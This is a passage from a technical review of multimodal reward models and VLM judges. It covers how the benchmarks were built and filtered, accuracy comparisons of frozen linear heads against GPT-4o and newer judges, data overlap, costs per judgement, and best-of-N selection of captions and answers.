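Chen and colleagues built MJ-Bench mostly from pairs of pictures in which one has a known fault. To make the quality pairs, they took a normal picture and blurred it or distorted a hand, face or limb. For some safety pairs, they covered the offensive part of a picture with a harmless object. For alignment, the VLM LLaVA-NeXT-34B chose pairs from three public datasets, and people verified them. A scorer's accuracy on these pairs shows how often it notices the fault. This is easier to check than whether it shares people's taste, but noticing faults is only part of taste.

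### What the filters do to the scores

Filtering makes a benchmark harder, but not equally hard for every scorer. Li, Wei and colleagues had four small VLMs judge every general and hallucination pair three times each, and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong in at least two of the three tries. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, later scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs and 31.6% on the general ones. It scored 51.1% on the reasoning pairs, which were not filtered this way.

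The filter also lowered the scores of models that were not used for filtering. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 38.4% on the hallucination pairs, so prompted VLMs evidently share many errors. Some competent models score below chance on VL-RewardBench because it contains the pairs that mislead judges of that generation. When Li, Wei and colleagues sampled pairs at random instead, Gemini models exceeded 95%.

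A score read from hidden states or token probabilities may not share these errors. The untrained log-likelihood of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached 59.8% on the hallucination pairs, far above the small judges, though it is probably not a better judge in general. The filter may therefore favour heads over prompted models, including GPT-4o, on these pairs.

The filter for Multimodal RewardBench 2 was milder. Nine judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, compared each pair of generated outputs in both orders, and Hu and colleagues dropped a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This removed pairs that nearly all the judges got wrong as well as pairs that nearly all got right, so it didn't select for errors as the VL-RewardBench filter did. It still lowers the nine judges' measured accuracy, because they were presumably right on most of the pairs it removed.

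### How often people agree

For Multimodal RewardBench, three annotators judged whether each general response was correct, and after Yasunaga and colleagues improved the instructions, all three agreed 75% of the time. When three yes-or-no votes are not unanimous, one of the three possible pairs of annotators still agrees. Two annotators therefore agreed on average

$$0.75 + \frac{0.25}{3} = 83\%$$

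of the time.

A scorer could match the labels more often than the 83% rate at which two annotators agree without being better than people at the task, because each label is a majority vote of three annotators. Suppose each annotator is right with probability $h$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree with probability $h^2+(1-h)^2$, which is 0.83 when $h$ is about 0.91. The majority of three is then right with probability $h^3 + 3h^2(1-h)$, or about 0.98.

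It is optimistic to assume that annotators err independently, since they tend to struggle with the same responses. Where tastes differ, there may also be no right answer for a vote to find. In that case, agreement between individuals does limit what a score can mean, because a scorer that always matches the majority will still disagree with many of the people it is supposed to represent.

On a sample of 100 pairs from VL-RewardBench, Cohen's kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70. If both choices were equally common, that average would correspond to 85% agreement.

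Hu and colleagues report 95.6% agreement for the three tasks with generated images, but only after dropping pairs if the three ratings were more than four points apart, the average rating was too close to the middle of the scale, or the majority vote was a tie. About half of the annotated pairs remained. The 95.6% shows that the remaining labels are clear, but two people would agree less often on pairs chosen at random.

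The filters also widen the gap between people and judges, because the first removes pairs on which judges agree with each other and the second removes those on which people disagree. The 19-point difference between people (95.6%) and the best judge (76.3%) therefore overstates how far judges trail people in ordinary use.

### The frozen head against GPT-4o

Li and colleagues compared their linear head on the frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with published results for GPT-4o on three of these benchmarks:

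| Benchmark | Frozen 32B head | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% | +6.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, released pairs | 73.3% | 72.8% | +0.5 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 59.9% | 59.7% | +0.2 |

The released version of Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 of the original 5,211 pairs, because the licence for 500 pairs on hateful memes prevents redistribution. GPT-4o's published accuracy of 71.5% includes those pairs, on which it scored 58.8%. Without them its accuracy is 72.8%, which puts the head's 73.3% ahead by 0.5 points. Comparing the head with the published figure would inflate that lead to 1.8 points.

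Sampling error is large enough to matter for two of the three results. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

On VL-RewardBench, the standard error is 1.3 points for each scorer and 1.8 points for the difference, so the lead of 6.6 points is 3.6 standard errors. On Multimodal RewardBench, the lead of 0.5 points is about half a standard error, and Li and colleagues estimate that a lead of this size would need 13 times as many pairs to reach two standard errors. They also chose the head's probe layer on this benchmark, which gives the head a small advantage there.

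These calculations treat the two results as independent, although both scorers judged the same pairs. A paired comparison would use only the pairs where exactly one scorer was right, but it requires each scorer's verdict on every pair. If VL-RewardBench had 400 such pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points instead of 1.8. Li and colleagues could not make this comparison because the benchmark papers don't publish GPT-4o's individual verdicts.

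The three GPT-4o figures also come from different procedures. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o judged each pair five times in random order, and the majority verdict counted. On Multimodal RewardBench, it judged each pair once, in one order. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, it judged each pair in both orders and each verdict counted separately, so a judge that always picked the first output would score 50%. A head gives the same result in either order, so this last procedure doesn't lower its score.

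### Where the lead on VL-RewardBench comes from

More than the whole lead comes from the hallucination pairs:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Frozen 32B head | GPT-4o | Head's net gain in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 749 | 81.0% | 67.6% | +100 |
| Reasoning | 317 | 66.3% | 70.5% | −13 |
| General | 181 | 47.5% | 49.1% | −3 |

Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark, so overall accuracy mostly measures how well a scorer detects false descriptions. The head was trained on altered captions, which prepares it for this task, and the filter may have made the same pairs unusually hard for prompted judges. The head's 13.4-point lead is six standard errors, so it is real on these pairs, but it may be smaller on pairs that no VLM had filtered.

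GPT-4o leads on reasoning by only about one standard error. It drafted the labels and wrote some of the responses for the reasoning pairs, which could have helped it, although people checked the labels.

If each type of pair counts equally, the head scores 64.9% and GPT-4o 62.4%. This average is called macro accuracy, and later reward-model papers, such as *BaseReward* (2025), report it alongside overall accuracy to offset the uneven mix of tasks. The head's 2.5-point lead in macro accuracy is only about 1.1 standard errors, because the 181 general pairs count as much as the 749 hallucination pairs.

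The choice of average also changes how the head compares with trained reward models:

| Scorer | Overall accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1% | 69.0% |
| Frozen 32B head | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 62.4% |

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* ties with GPT-4o on overall accuracy, but on macro accuracy it leads GPT-4o by 7.6 points and the frozen head by 5.1, with a backbone of only 7 billion parameters. Either of the two trained reward models is therefore a better choice than the frozen head for scoring open-ended requests, because the frozen head's 47.5% on general pairs is no better than guessing.

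### The even result on Multimodal RewardBench

The near tie on Multimodal RewardBench hides large differences that cancel out:

| Category | Pairs | Frozen 32B head | GPT-4o | Head's net gain in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 623 | 72.6% | 62.6% | +62 |
| General preference | 654 | 63.6% | 69.0% | −35 |
| Knowledge | 630 | 64.3% | 72.0% | −49 |
| Mathematics | 514 | 73.9% | 67.6% | +32 |
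| Coding | 582 | 56.7% | 62.1% | −31 |
| Safety (bias) | 508 | 74.2% | 74.8% | −3 |
| Questions about images | 1,200 | 91.1% | 87.2% | +47 |

The head does best where one response contains an error about the picture. It trails by 5.4 points (about two standard errors) on general preference, the only category that directly measures what people like. The safety result is hard to interpret for either side because response length strongly affects these heads in that category.

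The net gain over all categories is 23 pairs, and the short questions about images contribute 47. Training the head may have had little to do with this, since the untrained log-likelihood of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL already reaches 89.2% on these questions, slightly above GPT-4o. A short answer, such as a number or an option, is easy to score by how likely the model would be to give it. On the five trainable categories, GPT-4o leads 66.7% to 66.0%.

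### The same backbone as a judge

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the head matches GPT-4o but trails its own backbone, which scores 64.6% when Hu and colleagues prompt it as a judge. This is the most informative comparison between the two kinds of scorer because it holds the model fixed. The judge leads by 4.7 points, which is more than four standard errors with about 4,000 pairs.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of using a head. Li and colleagues trained this head only on captions, while three of the benchmark's four tasks involve generated images. The judge's prompt also includes a detailed rubric for each task, which the head doesn't receive. A head trained on suitable pairs for each task might match the judge, but the judge needed no training pairs.

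### Newer judges

GPT-4o's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 is a low standard to meet, as the results of later judges show:

| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Interleaved text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
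| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, leads the frozen 32B head by 16.4 points, and newer judges may do better still. A linear head matches GPT-4o, but on this benchmark it does not match the proprietary judges that replaced GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's 51.9% on reasoning is close to chance. The model was right about 50% of the time when both responses included images and about 56% when both were text only. When only one response included images, GPT-4o strongly favoured that one. It was right about 80% of the time when people preferred the response with images and about 18% when they preferred the text. GPT-5 has the same tendency, scoring 88.2% and 38.9% in those two cases. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the two figures differ by 17.9 points.

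Judges also agree with people less often when both outputs come from the same generator. On generated images, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same one. The gap was similar for other leading judges on the three tasks with generated images. A generator's general style can help to separate its outputs from another generator's, but not from each other. The lower figure is therefore the relevant one for choosing among a single generator's outputs.

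Asking a judge several times and taking a vote does not help much. With nine votes per pair, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini 2.5 models improved by about one point on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and the Qwen3-VL models did not improve.

### Trained scorers of generated images

Hu and colleagues also tested scorers that others had trained on human preferences. On the text-to-image pairs, ImageReward scored 54.0%, HPSv2 54.7% and PickScore 58.6%. HPSv3, which uses the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its backbone, scored 60.2%, about the same as GPT-4o. That backbone scored only 50.4% when prompted as a judge, so preference training added nearly 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14 points higher than HPSv3.

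The results for editing are closer. EditReward, which was trained to score edited images and uses the same 7-billion-parameter backbone, reached 67.2% on single-image edits. That is about the same as the much larger open model Qwen3-VL-32B used as a judge (66.4%), but below GPT-5 (74.3%).

Hu and colleagues suggest that older scorers do poorly because they were trained on images from earlier generators. They may have learned to penalise faults that newer generators rarely produce. This is plausible, but the older scorers also have weaker backbones, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

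On MJ-Bench, LLaVA-Reward did much better than the early CLIP-based scorer, though the size of the lead depends on the treatment of ties:

| Objective | Ties | CLIP-based scorer | LLaVA-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Included | 38.1% | 66.1% |
| Alignment | Left out | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| Safety | Included | 12.7% | 55.2% |
| Safety | Left out | 33.3% | 92.1% |

With ties included, LLaVA-Reward leads the CLIP-based scorer by 28 points on alignment. Without ties, the lead is under 7 points, so most of the 28 comes from that scorer's many ties. On safety, the lead is large whether or not ties are included. The CLIP-based scorer's 33.3% on safety is below chance, perhaps because it measures only how well a picture matches its text, and an unsafe picture can match its text well.

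In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested judges on MJ-Bench and found that GPT-4o was the best on average. CLIP-based scorers did better than open VLMs on alignment and image quality, but worse on safety and on bias between demographic groups. The bias test measures how similarly a scorer rates pictures of different people in the same occupation. It has no preferred image, so a scorer that gave every picture the same score would get a perfect result.

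### Overlap between training and test data

A scorer can also do well because it was trained on the test pairs. Li, Wei and colleagues took some of their hallucination pairs from RLAIF-V, which developers commonly use to train reward models. The 326 overlapping pairs mentioned earlier make up 26% of the benchmark.

Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V had an advantage of roughly 18 points on these pairs. That adds 4.7 points to overall accuracy, which is most of the frozen head's 6.6-point lead over GPT-4o.

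Removing the overlap can change which of two scorers ranks higher. On the full benchmark, the 2-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 73.5%, and a frozen head trained on word substitutions scored 70.9%. On the 921 clean pairs, the head scored 74.7% and the fine-tuned model 72.7%. That 2-point difference is about one standard error, so it is fair to treat the two as level.

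The same caution applies to Skywork-VL Reward, whose training data include RLAIF-V, one of the sources of VL-RewardBench. Its 73.1% on the benchmark may be a few points too high, and correcting for that would put its overall accuracy below that of the frozen 32B head. VL-RewardBench also draws on VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID, so training on any of these could also inflate a model's score.

Li and colleagues checked their training captions for images that also appear in the benchmarks. They reduced every image to a 256-bit fingerprint and treated two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most ten bits. They found no shared images with VL-RewardBench or the prompts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and five among the 4,711 pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, so the head's training data is unlikely to have inflated its scores. The check does not cover the data used to train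 Qwen3-VL before the head was attached. That data could still overlap with the benchmarks, as could the training data of GPT-4o and the other proprietary judges.

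## What each scorer costs to build and run

A head and a judge with similar accuracy can differ greatly in cost. The main costs are collecting labels, training, making each judgement, and maintaining the scorer. Users of a proprietary judge pay mainly for the judgements, while those who build a head pay for labels and training first, and then usually much less for each judgement.

### Labels

Human labels can easily cost more than the training. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons between answers to questions about videos. The paper says the workers received fair market rates but gives no amount. If each comparison took one minute and workers earned $15 an hour, a comparison would cost 25 cents and the whole collection about $23,500. The real figure may well be higher, because workers have to watch the video first.

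Disagreement between annotators raises the cost of each usable label. Yang and colleagues had to discard 22% of their workers' combined preferences to get consistent rankings, because some of the preferences formed cycles. Hu and colleagues kept about half of the pairs they had annotated for Multimodal RewardBench 2, which roughly doubles the cost of each remaining pair.

Constructed pairs avoid these costs. Li and colleagues produced 22,000 pairs of original and edited captions in 10 seconds on one CPU core. Image pairs take longer because a generator has to render both images. At about 7 GPU-seconds per image, their 1,212 image pairs took about 5 GPU-hours, and 15,000 would take about 58.

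### Training

Training a linear head takes almost no time once the backbone's hidden states are stored. Li and colleagues trained 540 heads, each with different settings, on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in about nine GPU-minutes, or one second per head. The hidden states also take up little space. An averaged hidden state of 2,048 numbers takes 4 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so 15,000 pairs need about 120 megabytes for one layer and 3.4 gigabytes for all 28.

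Li and colleagues also state that their method needs about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning. That figure leaves out the forward passes through the backbone, which both methods need. A rough count that includes them gives a much smaller saving.

Let one forward pass of a preference pair through the language model cost one unit. Fine-tuning also needs a backward pass, which typically costs about two more. The 2B fine-tuning run processed 400 batches of 256 pairs, so it cost about

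$$400 \times 256 \times 3 = 307{,}200 \text{ units}.$$

The head needs 15,000 units to compute and store the states of its 15,000 pairs and almost nothing after that, so its total is about a twentieth of what fine-tuning needs. The saving also depends on storing the states. The head's training processed 200 batches of 1,024 pairs, and recomputing the states for each batch would have taken 204,800 units, two thirds as much as fine-tuning.

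*FrEVL* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2025) trains a larger network, with 68.4 million weights, on top of frozen CLIP encoders. Computing and storing the encoders' outputs in advance cut training time from 84 hours to 24.

An adapted model's hidden states cannot be stored this way because they change during training. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-Reward on four A6000 GPUs and found that full fine-tuning took 15 hours, or 110%, longer than LoRA. LoRA training must therefore have taken about 14 hours, or 55 GPU-hours. That is far more than a linear head needs, but it would still cost only about $110 at $2 per GPU-hour.

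### The time for one judgement

Zhou and colleagues timed LLaVA-Reward and five other open scorers of generated images:

| Scorer | Parameters | How it produces the score | Seconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-score | 13 billion | Token probability | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-Reward | 4.2 billion | Head on hidden states | 0.35 |
| ImageGuard | 7 billion | Written answer | 0.85 |
| VQAScore | 11 billion | Token probability | 2.81 |
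| LlavaGuard | 7 billion | Written answer with reasons | 4.30 |
| EvalAlign | 13 billion | Written answer with reasons | 7.01 |

The two slowest scorers write a long explanation, which requires a pass through the model for every token. The type of scorer doesn't fully explain the differences in speed, since VQAScore and LLaVA-score both read a token probability and are similar in size, yet one takes eleven times as long as the other. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on A6000 and A100 GPUs and don't give a batch size for these timings, so the numbers are a rough guide to the speed of other systems.

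Freezing the backbone reduces the compute needed for training but does not speed up scoring, because the image and text still have to go through the backbone. The head's 2,048 multiplications are negligible by comparison. Stopping at the probe layer could save compute during scoring, since the layers above it cannot affect the score. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, this would skip 12 of the 36 layers.

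Timings that start from stored features leave out most of this computation. Bourigault and Bourigault included the frozen encoders in their timings and still found their system faster than BLIP, at 512 items a second against 172. They report a 2.3-fold speed-up, but the two rates give a ratio of 3.0.

Cost depends on the number of input tokens as well as the size of the backbone. On image benchmarks, Yang and colleagues measured an average input of 4,896 tokens for Qwen3-VL-4B and 2,636 for Molmo2-4B, another open VLM. On video, the averages were 2,180 tokens for Qwen3-VL and 12,539 for Molmo2. Two backbones of the same size can therefore differ severalfold in cost, depending on how they encode images and video.

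### Choosing among 16 candidates

To pick the best of 16 images for one prompt, a head scores each image once, which takes 16 passes. A judge that compares every pair in both orders needs

$$\frac{16\times 15}{2}\times 2 = 240 \text{ calls}.$$

A knockout tournament among 16 images needs far fewer calls. Each comparison eliminates one image, so finding a winner takes 15 comparisons, or 30 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. The tournament is less reliable, because one wrong verdict can eliminate the best image. If the judge picks the best image 80% of the time in each round, that image wins all four rounds in only 41% of tournaments.

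A judge can also see all the candidates in a single call. Yang and colleagues tested this with four written answers to each of 240 questions about images, comparing it with a vote over all six pairs:

| Judge | Best answer chosen, six comparisons | Best answer chosen, one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% |
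| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 40.0% |

The extra calls made no clear difference for the proprietary judges, since 2 points is within sampling error on 240 questions. The open models varied more, and R1-Reward, a model trained to compare pairs, lost almost 19 points. Four answers are much easier to compare at once than 16 images, so using a single call for 16 would need testing first.

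### A priced example

At LLaVA-Reward's speed of 0.35 seconds per image, scoring 16 generated images for each of 1,000 prompts takes about 1.6 GPU-hours. This costs 3.11 dollars at the illustrative rent of 2 dollars an hour.

For the judge, OpenAI's price list gives these rates per million tokens:

| Model | Input, dollars | Output, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 |
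| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 |

Suppose an image counts as 1,000 tokens, the instructions and prompt take another 500, and the judge writes 200 tokens. A comparison of two images then uses 2,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens. With GPT-6 Sol, that costs 0.5 cents for the input and 0.2 cents for the output. The bill for all 1,000 prompts depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Calls | Luna, dollars | Sol, dollars | Astra, dollars |
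|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 images in one call | 1,000 | 1.75 | 35 | 175 |
| A rating of each image | 16,000 | 4 | 80 | 400 |
| Knockout, both orders | 30,000 | 10.50 | 210 | 1,050 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240,000 | 84 | 1,680 | 8,400 |

The head is cheaper than every option with Sol or Astra, usually by a wide margin. But Luna with a single call costs less than the head, and Luna rating each image costs about the same, so proprietary judges are no longer always more expensive. The table doesn't include accuracy, so a user would need to check that the cheapest model judges images well enough.

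The totals depend considerably on the assumed token counts. If an image counted as 4,000 tokens, a comparison with Sol would cost 1.9 cents instead of 0.7. If the judge also produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning, billed as output, it would cost 2.7 cents. CloudZero, which sells cost-management software, reports that OpenAI's slower Batch and Flex services halve Astra's rates. OpenAI also charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, which saves money when every call starts with the same long rubric.

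GPT-4o is no longer cheap either. PE Collective's *GPT-4o Pricing* (2026), a third-party page from April, lists it at 2.50 dollars for input and 10 dollars for output. With the same token counts, a comparison costs 0.83 cents, slightly more than with GPT-6 Sol.

The same prices apply when a judge labels training data. Labelling 15,000 pairs in both orders with Sol would cost 210 dollars. Having people judge each pair once would cost 3,750 dollars in total, at the wage and speed assumed above.

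### When a head pays for itself

Building a head costs money before it produces a single score. Let $F$ be that initial cost, and let $c_J$ and $c_H$ be the costs per prompt of the judge and the head. The head becomes the cheaper option after

$$n = \frac{F}{c_J - c_H}$$

prompts, provided that the judge costs more per prompt. Suppose labels, training, testing and staff time come to 5,000 dollars. With the head at 0.31 cents per prompt, the break-even points are:

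| Judge and method | Cents per prompt | Prompts until the head is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, knockout | 105 | 4,800 |
| Sol, knockout | 21 | 24,000 |
| Sol, one call | 3.5 | 157,000 |
| Luna, knockout | 1.05 | 677,000 |
| Luna, one call | 0.175 | Never |

Staff time would probably make up most of the 5,000 dollars, because the compute for training is cheap. A team that can use an existing scorer without retraining it spends much less up front and breaks even sooner.

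The calculation also assumes that the GPU is busy the whole time it is rented. At the same rent, a GPU kept available all day costs 48 dollars, however many prompts it scores. The Sol knockout is then cheaper than the head below about 230 prompts a day. The GPU could score about 15,400 prompts a day at full load, so the head's cost advantage depends on steady use.

### Several responses in one pass

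Yang and colleagues tried to make heads cheaper by scoring all the responses to a prompt together. Their model reads the image and question once, followed by all $N$ responses with a special token between them. A small two-layer network reads the hidden state at the last token of each response and returns its score, $r_i$. Training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r_i}},$$

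which raises the best response's score relative to the others. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The backbone, Molmo2-4B, has LoRA adapters, so it is adapted and not frozen.

On one H100 GPU with four responses, the method was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring for video, but only about 2.0 times as fast for images. A token count explains the difference. Let the shared image and question take $v$ tokens and each response $r$ tokens. Separate scoring processes $N(v+r)$ tokens and joint scoring $v+Nr$, so the saving is roughly

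$$\frac{N(v+r)}{v+Nr}.$$

With $N=4$ and shared content three times as long as a response, the ratio is 2.3, which matches the reduction in computation that Yang and colleagues measured for images. At these lengths, the ratio stays below 4 however large $N$ is. A video has far more tokens than a response, so the ratio for video is close to $N$.

The method saves very little for generated images, because each response is a separate image and the responses share only a short prompt. With a 50-token prompt and four images of 1,000 tokens each, the ratio is 1.04.

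A system that scores each response separately can get the same saving, processing $v+Nr$ tokens, if it stores the computation for the shared image and question and reuses it. That computation is identical for every response because tokens depend only on what comes before them. The separate scorer in the experiment repeated the computation every time, so the measured speed-up may largely disappear against one that reuses it.

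Joint scoring could still be worthwhile if seeing the other responses improves accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on the same 73,000 examples. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks and separate scoring 54.0%. The results with Qwen3-VL-4B were mixed:

| Benchmark | Joint scoring | Separate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, macro accuracy | 63.6% | 67.4% |
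| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Best of four answers about images | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| Pairs of answers about videos | 64.9% | 58.1% |
| Best of four answers about videos | 47.5% | 40.6% |

Separate scoring was better on all three benchmarks with pairs of answers about images, while joint scoring was better on video and at choosing among four answers. Whether joint scoring is better therefore depends on the backbone and the task. Yang and colleagues timed the method with up to 16 responses but tested its accuracy with at most four.

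The final Molmo2 model, trained on 436,000 examples, reached a macro accuracy of 82.2% on VL-RewardBench. But the figure may be inflated, because its training data include RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision, which are all sources of that benchmark.

Joint scoring also lets the order of the responses affect their scores, a problem that separate heads avoid. The model scores the first response before it has processed the others, and the last after it has processed them all. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to discourage position bias. Checking several orders at test time would reduce the saving. Because scores can depend on the other responses, adding a candidate later means running the whole group again.

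### Upkeep

The price of a proprietary judge can change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI was lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the price per million tokens fell from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) says GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper still, was released on 22 September.

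These cuts reduced the price of one image comparison from 0.37 cents to 0.035 cents in under two months. The break-even point for a Luna knockout rose from 46,000 prompts before the first cut to 677,000 now. Prices can also rise for users who want the strongest model. Yotta Labs notes that GPT-6 Astra launched at double the list price of the previous flagship.

A change in the model itself is harder to notice. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, scores from before and after the update are no longer comparable, and if it withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the earlier evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the default snapshot, the version that answers requests, under the same name as the model, with no date to alert users to a change. Users can check for changes by judging the same set of labelled pairs again at intervals. Judging 1,000 pairs in both orders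 would cost 14 dollars with GPT-6 Sol and 70 dollars with Astra.

Using a judge through an API also means sending the images to the provider, which may be unacceptable at any price for medical scans, private photographs or unreleased designs. OpenAI offers endpoints that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, for 10% more, but the images still leave the organisation. Running an open-weight model on the organisation's own hardware, with a head or as a judge, avoids this. Renting a GPU only partly avoids it, because the images still pass through another company's machines.

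An organisation that keeps its own copy of the backbone and head can use the same scorer indefinitely. If it changes the backbone, it has to fit a new head, because the old weights don't match the new hidden states and the best probe layer may be different. It can reuse the old training pairs. At LLaVA-Reward's speed, passing both responses of 15,000 pairs through the new backbone would take about three GPU-hours and cost about 6 dollars. The new scores will have a different scale and zero point, so users will also have to reset any thresholds and weights.

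## Using the scores to select and train outputs

A preference score can improve a generator's outputs in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the generator produces N candidates for a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the generator itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Su and colleagues give the usual training objective, which is to maximise

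$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[s(x,y)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $p$ is the generator in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator, and the KL divergence measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\gamma$ keeps $p$ closer to $p_{\text{ref}}$.

### Why pair accuracy is not enough

Both uses are harder for a scorer than ranking benchmark pairs. The candidates for a prompt all come from one generator, so they are harder to tell apart than outputs from different generators. The scorer also has to rank the top of a long list correctly, and any output it badly overrates will end up there.

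Suppose a scorer ranks outputs perfectly except for one flaw, which appears in 1% of outputs and always earns the top score. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed output, so pair accuracy is about 98%. But when the scorer chooses from 16 candidates, it selects a flawed output 15% of the time, because at least one candidate has the flaw that often. With 50 candidates, the rate rises to 39%.

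Reinforcement learning can make the flaw common. The generator that maximises the objective above is

$$p^{*}(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

If flawed outputs score 5, all others score 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, the flawed share rises from 1% to 60%. Doubling every score would raise the share above 99%, because this kind of training depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Best-of-N selection would still pick the same outputs, since it depends only on the order.

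### Sixteen captions for one picture

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested how well their frozen-backbone heads select outputs. The 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL each generated 16 candidates for each of 2,500 prompts. Two sets of 500 were captioning prompts with photographs from COCO, a public collection with labelled objects. The rest were 500 questions each from MathVista and MMMU, which are collections of questions about images, and 500 hard questions that Claude wrote.

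For captions, the researchers used CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the picture. It checks the mentioned objects against COCO's labels. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are wrong. If a caption mentions a dog, a bench and a car but the picture has no car, the caption counts as hallucinated for CHAIRs, and one of its three object mentions counts as wrong for CHAIRi.

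The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the generator writes one caption by always taking the most probable next token. Averaged over both generators and both prompt sets, CHAIRs was 37.1% for greedy decoding, 39.1% for a random candidate and 39.7% for the candidate that the 8B perturbation-trained head scored highest. A perfect selector would have reached 7.7%, so most sets of 16 contained a caption without invented objects. The head picked such captions no more often than random selection did, and the other perturbation-trained heads also did no better than greedy decoding.

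This is surprising, because the same heads nearly always ranked a caption above a copy with one added error. It happens partly because an added error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a set of candidates. Independently written captions also differ in wording, length and detail, which all affect the score. If the scores are roughly normal, an average lead of that size puts an accurate caption ahead of an inaccurate one only about 58 to 78% of the time.

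A head trained to prefer the generator's own captions over edited copies did no better than greedy decoding or random choice. The head that had learned to prefer human-written captions over model-written ones did worse than random choice, with a CHAIRs of 42.3%.

Benchmark accuracy was also a poor guide to selection. The 2B head trained on edits that CLIP could detect scored about 60% on the trainable categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for the 8B head. Yet captions selected with the 2B head had a CHAIRs 3.8 points lower than those selected with the 8B head.

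### Sixteen answers to a hard question

When a question has a short answer, one can choose among candidates by majority vote, which requires no scorer. On MathVista and MMMU, voting beat the heads of Li and colleagues by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Results on the hard questions depended on which model wrote the answers:

| Way of choosing | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
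| Greedy decoding | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| Shortest answer | 58.0% | 44.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Log-likelihood under the untrained 2B model | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| 2B head | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B head | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect selector | 94.0% | 88.4% |

On average, 85% of the 8B model's candidates for a question gave the same answer, but that answer was wrong about a third of the time. Voting cannot correct these errors because most candidates share them. The 2B head beat voting by 10.8 points, but log-likelihood, which needed no training, beat voting by 9.2, and the 1.6-point difference is within sampling error. Most of the benefit therefore came from scoring the candidates with a second model, and the caption training added little or nothing.

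A scorer may be more useful if it comes from a different model than the generator, because the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. In both columns, the head on the other model's backbone outperformed the head on the generator's own. Log-likelihood under the 2B model also beat voting on the 8B model's answers, but not on the 2B model's own answers. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the gaps between the heads are only 2.0 and 3.6 points, and the 2B head was slightly better for both generators on a subset of counting and spatial questions.

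Length does not explain the 2B head's advantage. The head tends to favour shorter responses, but always choosing the shortest answer was by far the worst method.

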